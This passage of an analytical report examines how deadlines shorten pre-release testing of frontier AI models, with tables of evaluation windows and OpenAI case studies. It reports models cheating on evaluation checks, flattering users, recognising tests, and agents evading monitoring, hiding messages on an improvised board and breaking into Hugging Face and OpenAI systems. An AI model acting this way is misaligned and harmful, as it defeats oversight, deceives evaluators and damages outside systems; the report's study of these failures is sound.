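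IT projects have a similar average cost overrun but more very large ones. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think*, studied 1,471 projects and found an average cost overrun of 27 per cent. But one project in six went over its budget by an average of 200 per cent and over its schedule by almost 70 per cent. A manager who adds 27 per cent to every budget will still be badly short on some projects. If an AI developer's tests behaved similarly, a four-week programme would occasionally take nearly seven weeks, and one spare week would not cover the delay.

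Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl argued that honest mistakes could not explain such results, because honest forecasters should guess too high about as often as too low and should have learned from their errors over 70 years. The researchers concluded that the best explanation was strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters made their projects look cheap to get them approved. Interviews by the American planning scholar Martin Wachs support this conclusion. Some forecasters told him that their superiors or clients had pressed them to change their numbers.

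In later work, Flyvbjerg gave optimism bias a larger role. He argued that it is the main cause of overruns when forecasters face little political or organisational pressure, and that misrepresentation matters more as the pressure rises. This is plausible, but project records alone can't separate optimism bias from misrepresentation.

The project management researchers Peter Love and Lavagnon Ika reject much of this account. In *The Cost Performance of Transportation Projects* (2019), written with two colleagues, and in related papers, they argue that overruns mostly have ordinary causes, such as clients changing what they want, design mistakes, unexpected ground conditions, and faulty work that has to be redone. They also object that Flyvbjerg infers what forecasters believed or intended from how projects turned out.

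Much of the disagreement is about which figure to measure the overrun from. Suppose a government approves a railway at a cost of 100, then adds a station, signs a contract for 130 and finally pays 137. The overrun is 37 per cent if measured from the original decision, as Flyvbjerg prefers, but about 5 per cent if measured from the contract. Love and Ika consider the early figure a poor baseline because the project has changed so much since approval.

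Flyvbjerg and several colleagues replied to such criticism in *Five Things You Should Know About Cost Overrun* (2018). They argued that the original estimate is the right baseline because officials relied on it when they decided to build. They added that an unbiased forecaster would allow for late changes and bad ground from the start because both are so common. Their argument about the baseline is a good one. If a minister would have rejected the railway at 137, it hardly matters that the builders kept close to their contract. But Love and Ika are right that overruns alone don't reveal motives. Selection may also explain some of the pattern, because a government that funds whichever projects look cheapest will tend to pick those with underestimated costs.

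The choice of baseline would matter just as much in a study of AI testing. Suppose that before training begins, a developer sets aside six weeks for tests. Training runs late, so the developer cuts this to three weeks and finishes the tests in that time. It met its final schedule, but testing got only half the time originally planned. A company that records only the final plan would have no evidence of a problem, and it could make little use of reference class forecasting, Flyvbjerg's preferred remedy, which predicts a project's outcome from those of similar past projects.

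### Software written in a hurry

*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2020) reviews research on how software teams work when time is short. Programmers and testers often worked faster under pressure, but the quality of their work tended to suffer. The studies measured pressure in different ways, and many relied on what staff remembered or on students doing short tasks, so the review can't be used to estimate how many extra defects a lost week would cause.

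Defect counts from before release can also mislead, because shorter testing finds fewer defects. Suppose a program has 100 defects. A full round of tests finds 80, so users get 20. A shortened round finds only 50, which makes the program look better before launch, but users get the other 50. To measure the harm from shortened testing, researchers need to count the defects that appear after release, as the drug studies do with adverse effects. Similarly, when an AI developer reports few problems after a short test, the test may have missed others.

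Adding testers can reduce the harm done by a short testing period. In *More Testers* (2013), Mäntylä and Itkonen compared one person testing a program for about ten hours with five people testing it for two hours each. The five found 71 per cent more defects, probably because different people notice different things. A frontier developer could invite more external evaluators when the testing window is short. But this doesn't work for every test. Five teams can't finish a three-week trial in three days, and a team that needs a week to learn how to use the model will find little in a two-day window.

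More time may not fix the problem if staff have reasons to hide shortcuts. Austin (2001) modelled programmers who care about quality but worry that missing a deadline will harm their careers. A programmer who is running late can skip some checks without anyone noticing. Adding spare time to every deadline helps some programmers, but makes it more embarrassing to be the only one who finishes late. A very tight deadline can remove the temptation to skip checks, because when nearly everyone misses it, being late no longer suggests that a person is bad at the job.

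Austin's result depends on managers not punishing people for missing deadlines when missing them is normal. That condition would be hard to meet before an AI launch, because people would probably mind if a product announced to customers were late. It might hold for internal dates, if the developer doesn't announce a launch until the tests are finished.

Not all field data show that schedule pressure matters. Nan and Harter (2009) studied projects at a large technology company and expected moderate schedule pressure to help and severe pressure to hurt. They found this pattern for tight budgets but not for tight schedules. However, they measured project time and effort after adjusting for quality, so their result is little evidence of whether hurried teams release more defects.

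### How these settings compare with an AI release

The settings differ from an AI release in who chooses the date, whether anyone can undo a bad decision and how quickly the harm becomes visible:

| Setting | Who sets the deadline | Can anyone withdraw the product? | How soon harm shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | Law, or the regulator's own habits | Yes, but patients have already taken it | Often after years |
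| Year-end purchases | Budget rules | Sometimes, at a cost | Months or years |
| Large construction projects | Governments and promoters | Rarely, once building is under way | Overruns appear during the work |
| Ordinary software | The company or its client | Usually, or it can issue a repair | Often within days, but some security holes stay hidden for years |
| Frontier AI model | Mostly the developer | Yes, unless the developer has published the weights | From hours to years, and some harm may never be traced |

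AI developers mostly set their own launch dates and can postpone them without breaking the law. These dates are therefore more like the end of the year at the FDA than the agency's legal deadlines. But developers have rivals and sell the products they are judging, whereas FDA reviewers earn nothing from a drug's sales. If reviewers still hurry at the end of the year, developers probably hurry to meet their launch dates too.

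A quick release is more reasonable when the product can be withdrawn. If a developer can switch off a faulty model within hours, the loss from releasing it is smaller and another week of testing is worth less. *US postmarketed drug removals* explains that a boxed warning lets a drug stay on the market, while a withdrawal means that the risk is too hard to manage for the approved use. An AI developer can similarly take steps short of withdrawal, such as adding a safeguard or restricting who may use a model. None of these measures can undo harm that has already happened, and they don't help once outsiders have copied the model's weights.

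A developer also can't react to harm it doesn't know about. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, the median time from approval to the first safety event was 4.2 years. It was 2.2 years in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, which covered 52 cancer drugs that the FDA had approved early, based on limited evidence. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in May 1999, just inside its six-month deadline, and the drug stayed on sale until September 2004.

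Some failures of AI models appear much sooner, because millions of people may try a new model on its first day and many will try to get around its safeguards. A team can learn from those failures before the next launch. Other harms appear slowly, as they can with drugs. If a model helped somebody plan an attack that took two years to prepare, or gradually made its users worse at their jobs, the developer might have released dozens of newer models before anyone noticed. By then it would be hard to tell which release had been rushed, or whether another week of tests would have revealed the problem.

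## How much testing time AI developers report

Researchers were able to study the effect of deadlines at the FDA because every drug has a filing date and an approval date. AI developers disclose much less about their testing. Some system cards mention how long an external evaluator had access to the model, and some evaluators publish the figure, but many models have no published figure. Since late 2024, most of the disclosed access periods have been between a few days and three weeks, and they have not steadily shortened.

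### Reported testing windows

Substack author miclchen collected many of the published figures in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research for this list, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, so some errors may remain. The other entries in the table come from Anthropic's system cards, METR's (2026) evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

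| Model | Released | Evaluator | Reported testing time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruitment began about 7 months before launch; length of access not stated | miclchen |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | External groups | "A number of weeks" | miclchen |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Outside experts | About 2.5 months before launch, inferred from dates | miclchen |
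| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | External evaluators | 1 week | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |
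| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | miclchen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026, to selected partners | METR | Not stated | METR |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Not stated | Anthropic |

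Some of these figures count the days an evaluator had access, others count the days it spent testing, and some may leave out weekends. OpenAI reported that METR's work on o3 and o4-mini took 15 days, while METR reported three weeks. Both may be right, because three weeks contain 15 working days.

The length of the testing window also doesn't show whether the developer had time to act on the findings. METR received GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August, six days before launch. For o1-preview, METR stopped testing three days before launch. METR received GPT-4.5 only a week before release, according to a copy of its report kept by Longterm Wiki, so OpenAI would have had no time before launch to fix a problem that took METR the full week to find.

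Testing times are easiest to compare fairly when the evaluator and developer stay the same. METR had about a week to test OpenAI's models in late 2024 and early 2025, three weeks for o3 and GPT-5, and two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The UK institute had less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5, eight days for Opus 4.5 and three working days for Opus 4.6, but three figures are too few to establish a trend. The older entries for GPT-4 and GPT-4o describe a different kind of testing, in which individual experts tried successive versions over months.

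Missing figures could bias the table in either direction. Developers have a reason to publicise a long testing window and not mention a short one, but evaluators that felt rushed have a reason to report it as a caveat. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 had its "most extensive evaluation period yet" before general availability, which could mean more days or more tests in the same number of days. The table omits this statement and anonymous accounts of shortened tests.

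### Why a shorter window may be reasonable

Long testing windows are harder to fit in now that developers release models so often. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and Opus 4.7 on 16 April, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7*, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI released competing models in between. Anthropic's system cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are dated 28 May and 24 July. These four Opus models came out about eight weeks apart on average, so a three-week window like METR's for GPT-5 would take up more than a third of the time between releases.

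Many of these releases are also smaller advances. Anthropic judged that neither Opus 4.8 nor Opus 5 was more capable overall than its best existing model. It wrote in the Opus 5 card that it may skip laborious studies for such models, including trials of how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks, because the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment.

The testing rule from earlier partly supports this reasoning. In that example, another week of testing was worth 25 when the chance of a serious flaw was 5 per cent. If a minor update has only a 1 per cent chance of such a flaw, the week is worth 5, and a developer that loses 15 by waiting should release the model. But if the risks were independent, ten such updates would have almost a 10 per cent chance of including at least one serious flaw.

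Automation also lets testers do more in a day. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used an AI model to run and score about 2,400 simulated investigations of how the new model behaved. For Opus 5, it ran about 3,200 and used AI to summarise more than a million records from the model's training. Testers can therefore do far more in eight days in 2026 than they could in 2023.

Running a test many times helps testers find rare behaviour. In one test of Opus 5, the UK institute started the model partway through a task in which it was already undermining safety research, to see whether it would continue. It continued in 2 of 1,482 runs. With only 100 runs, the institute would have had about a 13 per cent chance of seeing this at all. Automation saves less time on work that depends on people, such as designing a new kind of test or interpreting an odd result.

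### Developers' own accounts of time pressure

Anthropic acknowledges haste most clearly in a section of the Opus 4.6 card headed "On evaluation integrity under time pressure". Its staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively, through its programming tool Claude Code, to debug the software that was testing the model, analyse results and fix problems. A model with harmful aims could use this work to make itself look less capable. Anthropic also warned that teams on tight schedules may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

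Anthropic thought the danger was small in this case because its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent aims, and because it had found no evidence of such aims in Opus 4.6. The second reason depends on the quality of the tests, so it would be partly circular if Opus 4.6 had helped to repair them. The UK institute's separate tests offered some protection against this, but they covered only a few scenarios.

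Managers may have knowingly set a tight schedule, so time pressure alone is not evidence of the planning fallacy. Anthropic wrote that development timelines "remain compressed", so the company evidently did not consider the rush a one-off surprise. This is only weak evidence of a deliberate choice, because people with the planning fallacy also know that their earlier work overran. The original test schedule could help settle the question, but the card doesn't include it.

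Some of the tests had also become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied partly on the staff survey described earlier. The company said it might build more tests of long, complex tasks. More time before launch would have helped only if staff had used it to build those tests, which takes more work than rerunning existing ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that releasing the model was the right decision, but that Anthropic's process was breaking down and could not be relied on to reach the right decision for Opus 5.

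Anthropic asked Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model than Opus 4.7, to review a near-final draft of Opus 4.7's alignment assessment, the part of the card about whether the model might act on aims its makers did not intend. Mythos Preview wrote that the assessment "was assembled under real time pressure" and that there was less evidence from internal use than for some earlier releases. Anthropic broadly agreed with Mythos Preview's summary of the limitations, according to natural20's newsletter *So Anthropic just launched Opus 4.7*.

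The review is useful evidence about how Anthropic prepared the assessment, but it does not show that the conclusions were wrong. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic had asked whether the draft fairly summarised its internal investigations, not whether those investigations had reached the right answer. He also quoted a suggestion by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris that Anthropic test whether the reviewer would object to unreasonable drafts. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.7 was "largely well-aligned and trustworthy, though not fully ideal in its behavior".

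Anthropic repeated the exercise for Opus 5 with Claude Mythos 5 as the reviewer. The published review doesn't mention time pressure. Its two main criticisms were that the draft left out how Opus 5 behaved when directing other AI agents and understated how often the model made confident claims and later retracted them. Anthropic revised the draft and said it would study systems of several agents in future.

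The missing comment about time pressure is weak evidence that conditions had improved, because Anthropic published only a short summary and had told Mythos 5 not to base its answer on earlier reviews. One planned test was also unfinished at launch. In previous cards, Anthropic reported a bug bounty in which outsiders tried to trick its latest model with instructions hidden in web pages and other material. It was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it published the card, and promised to add the results later.

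### What a few days of testing can establish

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses. In that time, evaluators can run existing tests and try standard ways of getting around the safeguards, but they usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones to the model or repeat a test that failed. Charnock and colleagues based this on published evaluations, other research and discussions with experts. They did not compare short and long tests of the same model, so the size of the effect is unknown.

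In the earlier example, a model had a 5 per cent chance of a serious flaw. A clean result from a short test that catches 20 per cent of such flaws would lower that chance only to about 4 per cent, while one from a longer test that catches 70 per cent would lower it to about 1.6 per cent. An announcement that outside experts found no serious problems could refer to either test.

Apollo Research received an early version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, ten days before the launch. Apollo saw no extreme misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model often remarked that it might be in a test, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Apollo decided that learning much would take substantial new experiments and a significant amount of time. It gave no formal assessment and said its work should not count as evidence for or against the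 model's alignment.

The UK institute did reach findings in three working days. It looked mainly at whether Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research and found no instance of this. But it warned that the model might do so very rarely, or only when confident it would not be caught. When asked which of two conversations was a test, Opus 4.6 chose correctly 80 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for Opus 4.5. The institute's question was narrower than Apollo's, which Apollo judged needed more time.

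Evaluators can do some of the slow work between releases. When the UK institute tested Opus 5, it already had new methods for making its scenarios more realistic, based on joint research with Anthropic and others. Such preparation makes a short testing period more useful, unless the next model behaves in a way nobody prepared for.

Developers with more time and knowledge of a model can also get much more out of it. On one test of AI research skills, Anthropic more than doubled Opus 4.6's performance by replacing its standard scaffold with an experimental one. A scaffold is the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task. An external evaluator with a few days and a standard scaffold could have seriously underestimated the model on that test.

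Better access can partly make up for having less time to test. Evaluators often have "black-box" access, meaning they can send a model questions and read its answers but can't look inside it. Charnock and colleagues explain that evaluators who can also see the probabilities the model assigns to possible words can get a reliable result from fewer runs. But some flaws, such as a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour, are very hard to find without looking inside the model, and doing that well takes time. Extra documents may also be of little use if evaluators have no time to read them.

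Longer windows also have drawbacks. The developer has to assign staff to help the evaluators and may have to postpone the launch. The EU's code of practice considers 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations. If the developer keeps training the model during that time, the evaluators may test a version quite different from the one the public gets. The UK institute tested an early version of Opus 4.6 and later had to confirm that its findings appeared to hold for the final one.

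More days would not necessarily have solved METR's main problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, meaning the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In some cases it exploited flaws in the test to find out what the hidden checks were looking for. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts:

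| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based partly on other test scores OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI progress. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication, but METR said the review did not change its conclusions.

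METR found Sol's visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. A future model that showed less misbehaviour might be safer, or might only be better at hiding it. METR argued that no traditional pre-release test could determine which was true, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

Some outside testing has therefore moved away from launch dates. METR's *Updates* describe two exercises in 2026 in which outside researchers spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor AI agents inside the company. METR wrote in its *Progress Report* (2026) that, for risks from misaligned models, regular assessments of a whole company are much more promising than assessments of one model at its public release. If this approach spreads, the length of the testing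 window before a launch will be a weaker measure of how much outside scrutiny a developer gets.

### Announced and actual release dates

A missed launch date could show that a developer underestimated the work, which would be more direct evidence of the planning fallacy than a short testing window. Public announcements from OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI provide several cases:

| Model | What the company's chief executive announced | What happened |
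|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | Release by the end of 2024 | Released 17 February 2025 |
| Grok 3.5 | In late April 2025: an early version for subscribers the following week | xAI dropped this version and launched Grok 4 on 9 July |
| GPT-5 | In February 2025: release within "months"; in April: "a few months" | Released 7 August 2025 |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss | In June 2025: later in the summer; then planned for mid-July | Released 5 August 2025 |

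GPT-5 was not clearly late, because OpenAI had promised it only within "months". In April 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that combining the company's different kinds of model had been harder than expected, which fits the planning fallacy. But he also said that OpenAI had found a way to make GPT-5 much better than originally planned, and a company may sensibly postpone a product to improve it. Outside testing explains little of the wait, since METR did not receive the model until 10 July.

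The open-weight model is the best case for added testing. Altman announced in July that OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and noted that weights can't be recalled once they are public. OpenAI sought outside advice on its tests, and METR later published its recommendations and the company's response. Still, OpenAI had intended for months to publish the weights. If the extra tests were foreseeable, leaving them out of the July plan was a planning error, even if adding them later was the right decision. Safety is also a more flattering reason for a delay than technical trouble, so the public explanation alone can't establish why OpenAI delayed the release.

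Musk may name early dates for xAI because they attract publicity, and he seems to lose little when xAI misses them. He may also believe his forecasts, and the missed dates alone don't show which explanation is right.

Release dates announced shortly before a launch were sometimes accurate. Altman said on 4 April 2025 that o3 and o4-mini would probably arrive in a couple of weeks, and OpenAI released them 12 days later. Musk said Grok 4 would come just after 4 July, and it came on 9 July. Much of the work was probably finished when they made these announcements, which makes a release date easier to predict.

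A handful of well-known cases can't show how often developers misjudge their schedules. Companies that don't announce a launch date can't publicly miss one, and journalists pay more attention to delayed launches than to on-time ones. A late launch also doesn't show whether the tests were rushed. If training takes four weeks longer than planned and the company postpones the launch by three, the testers still lose a week.

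## Reported cases of AI release decisions made against a date

Outsiders learn why a company released a model when it did mostly from employees who talk to journalists, usually anonymously, and from the reviews companies publish after something goes wrong. Testing windows and missed launch dates rarely explain the timing. The best-documented cases all come from OpenAI. In most of them the company went ahead with the release despite warnings, but in September 2026 it cancelled a model a day before its developer conference.

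### GPT-4o and the launch party

OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation and interpret images, on 13 May 2024. It chose that date largely because Google was due to show new AI products at its own conference the next day, according to the Fortune article *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024).

In July, The Washington Post reported that some members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests for GPT-4o, according to three people familiar with the launch. The model was OpenAI's first big chance to use a new set of tests for catastrophic risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

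The tests took a week according to the Post and nine days according to Fortune. A source told Kahn and colleagues that people worked more than 20 hours a day and pleaded with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, for more time. Murati had sometimes delayed earlier launches when safety teams asked, but this time she said the date could not change. OpenAI launched the model on schedule with a preliminary finding that it was safe, though some of the testing was unfinished or unverified.

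A safety researcher later found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's limit for persuasion. OpenAI had rated this risk "medium" and had said it would not release a model rated "high". The company replied that the later tests had a methodological flaw and that its original rating was right. It also said that only its own safety and readiness checks determine its launch dates. A spokesperson told the Post that the launch had been stressful but that OpenAI had not cut corners and would allow more time in future.

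A member of the team that ran the catastrophic-risk tests gave the Post a more favourable account. He had realised in April that time would be short, and had agreed a fallback plan with Murati and other leaders. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. Staff rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. He thought a week was enough to complete the tests but admitted that the schedule had been squeezed. He said the team's reaction afterwards was "Let's not do it again."

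Other testing took much longer. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, more than 100 outside experts tried successive versions of the model from early March, two months before the launch, to late June, six weeks after it.

The planning fallacy explains little about that final week, because the team expected the shortage. Google's conference gave OpenAI a strong incentive to keep the date. The fallback plan also makes the party look less reckless, because if leaders had already agreed to the plan when they sent the invitations, they expected to launch some version of GPT-4o whatever the tests found.

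But a fallback plan works only if somebody recognises a bad result before the launch. The team had warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the risk ratings and advises the leadership, that it would have little time to analyse the results. The dispute about persuasion began after the model was public.

OpenAI's promise to allow more time would be a good test of present bias if outsiders could see whether the company kept it. OpenAI released its next major model, o1, on 12 September, about two months after the Post's story. Kahn and colleagues reported that many staff thought o1 was not ready, but that Altman pushed for a quick release, largely to impress investors in a funding round. The team that refines a model's answers normally finishes before launch, but it was still working on o1 afterward. METR had access to the model for six days.

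Two members of the board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, replied that OpenAI had tested o1 rigorously and released it safely. If OpenAI sincerely promised more testing time and then abandoned the promise when the next launch came, that would fit present bias. But the funding round was also a real reason to hurry. OpenAI has not published its internal test schedule for o1, so it may have kept the promise.

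### Days for o3, six months for GPT-4

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups had recently been given only days to test OpenAI's latest models. Testers had six months for GPT-4. The report relied on eight people familiar with the tests, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. The deadline was the launch of the reasoning model o3, which OpenAI released on 16 April.

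One person involved in testing o3 called OpenAI's haste "reckless" and said the company had tested more thoroughly when the technology mattered less. Someone familiar with the GPT-4 tests said they had revealed some dangerous abilities only after two months, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*.

The critics also objected to which models OpenAI tested. The company had said it would fine-tune models (train them further on specialised material) to see how dangerous a determined user could make them. The Financial Times reported that it had done this only with older, less capable models. A former employee also criticised the company for testing checkpoints, which are versions saved before training ends, instead of the model that customers would get.

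OpenAI answered that automation had made its tests faster and that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI also said that no common standard required fine-tuning and that the company followed best practice.

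Not every evaluator complained of having only days to test, since METR reported having three weeks for o3 and o4-mini. The comparison with GPT-4 is also rough. A danger found after two months may have been hard to find, or testers may not have looked for it earlier. Once they know about it, they can check the next model for it in an afternoon.

Automation helps less with dangers nobody has seen before. Suppose a new kind of flaw takes 60 days to find on average, with the same chance of finding it each day. Testers would find it about 95 per cent of the time in six months, and about 11 per cent of the time in a week. If automation made them five times as fast, they would still miss it in a week 56 per cent of the time.

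The testers blamed competition, and Heidecke described a deliberate compromise between speed and thoroughness. Both accounts imply that the company knew it was testing for less time, which suggests incentives more than a scheduling mistake. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the newspaper that no law obliged companies to tell the public what their models could do, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Without such a law, a company has less to lose by testing briefly. OpenAI's leaders may also have been too optimistic about what a few days of testing could reveal, but we can't tell from their public statements, because a company would defend its tests whether or not it privately doubted them.

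### The update that flattered its users

Later that month, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become sycophantic. It praised users too readily and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company described the mistake in unusual detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI did not mention a deadline in its review. The update was routine, the latest of several since the model's launch, and the company did not announce it in advance because it expected users to notice little change. The case is useful partly because it shows that a company can release an update despite warnings even when it faces no conference or rival's launch.

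The update had passed OpenAI's standard tests and done well in an A/B test, in which the company compares the reactions of users given a new version with those of other users. But some of the expert testers who chat with each model before release felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the problem for some time. The company gave more weight to the good results than to the testers' unease and released the update.

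OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Staff changed its system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its review, OpenAI described the launch as "the wrong call". It promised to test for sycophancy and to block future launches over problems with honesty or personality, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions.

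How bad the decision was depends partly on what the testers said. OpenAI wrote that nobody doing the hands-on tests had explicitly flagged sycophancy. According to The Decoder's summary of a later New York Times investigation, the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that this version, known internally as HH, was too sycophantic, but managers approved it because users in the A/B test came back more often. If that is right, the warning was much clearer than OpenAI suggested, and the company had a commercial reason to discount it.

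There is also a case for the decision. The newsletter Interconnects pointed out that odd models are common during development, that it is hard to say what is wrong with them, and that OpenAI had something like hundreds of signals to consider. A company that stopped a launch whenever a tester felt uneasy might release very little. OpenAI could also reverse this launch easily.

The good A/B result should still not have outweighed the testers' warning. If, for example, one update in ten has a serious behavioural flaw, and testers feel uneasy about 60 per cent of flawed updates and 20 per cent of sound ones, their unease raises the chance of a flaw from 10 to 25 per cent. Many people like flattery, so a flattering model may do as well as a sound one in an A/B test, and a good result would then leave the chance at 25 per cent.

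OpenAI had made the problem worse by training the update on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It then judged the update partly by the same kind of ratings, so the test was likely to share the flaw in the training. The simplest explanation for the decision is that OpenAI weighed the evidence badly, perhaps partly because it had an interest in keeping users. The planning fallacy and present bias aren't needed to explain it. The research on groups described earlier predicts a similar outcome, since a tester who has only a feeling can't show that it is right.

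### Warnings before the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. In September, The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the break-in to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the company could release the models on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no further security measures.

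The Times had seen the messages but did not name the models or their planned release dates. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company took safety concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He said it had slowed some development and was strengthening security during research and testing. He acknowledged that it needed to do so faster.

OpenAI had more than one chance to stop the tests, as its own technical report showed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the sequence:

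| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an AI agent using a software tool as an improvised message board, and agents going online without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff on call traced it to agents using the message board and decided that the test could continue |
| July | Agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories |
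| 19 July | Agents exploited a flaw in a machine beneath their test environment and went on to reach part of OpenAI's own cloud systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report |

The employees were right to worry about monitoring, since a later review found cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had noticed at the time. But following their advice might not have prevented the break-in. The tool raised an alert in June and people decided not to act on it, so better monitoring would have helped only if somebody had also been readier to stop a test.

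The role of the release date is also uncertain. The break-in involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already given to selected partners in June, and a second model, which carried out most of it. OpenAI first called the second model a "pre-release model", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but in August described it as a research model for internal use only. If OpenAI never planned to sell that model, a launch date can't directly explain why its tests went ahead, though pressure to finish other tests could still have left fewer staff to watch it.

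The executives' reply is nevertheless the clearest evidence in these cases that OpenAI put a date ahead of a precaution. They may have misjudged the danger even if they judged the schedule correctly. Suppose delaying a launch to improve monitoring would do OpenAI 15 units of harm, and a break-in would do 1,000. The delay would be worthwhile if the monitoring made a break-in at least 1.5 percentage points less likely. Executives who expected a smaller reduction may have been too optimistic about the risk, or they may have correctly judged it to be small and been unlucky.

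OpenAI itself faced consequences, which makes it harder to argue that the company simply passed the risk on to others. Its agents read 956 secrets stored in its own systems, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed it, and it delayed its next model, GPT-6 Astra. Executives who had foreseen this would probably have paid for better monitoring, even if they cared only about the company.

Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, blamed OpenAI's poor security and sloppy training, but said its rivals were not much better. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded models in training for getting around obstacles in unintended ways. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models attacked outside systems during tests. One company's launch schedule can't explain all of those incidents. Developers across the industry may have underestimated what their models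 would do in a test, a more widespread error than a rushed decision at OpenAI.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

After the break-in, OpenAI became more willing to delay a model. It had already slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests, after finding that the model's hacking ability might reach "critical", the top level in the company's risk framework. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and planned to give it to paying ChatGPT customers within days.

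OpenAI planned to release an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but confirmed on Monday 28 September that it had cancelled the release. Its developer conference in San Francisco, where it had often introduced new products, began the next day. Anthropic launched a new model, Sonnet 5.5, on the day of the cancellation, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. The conference and the rival release would have made a launch especially attractive at that time.

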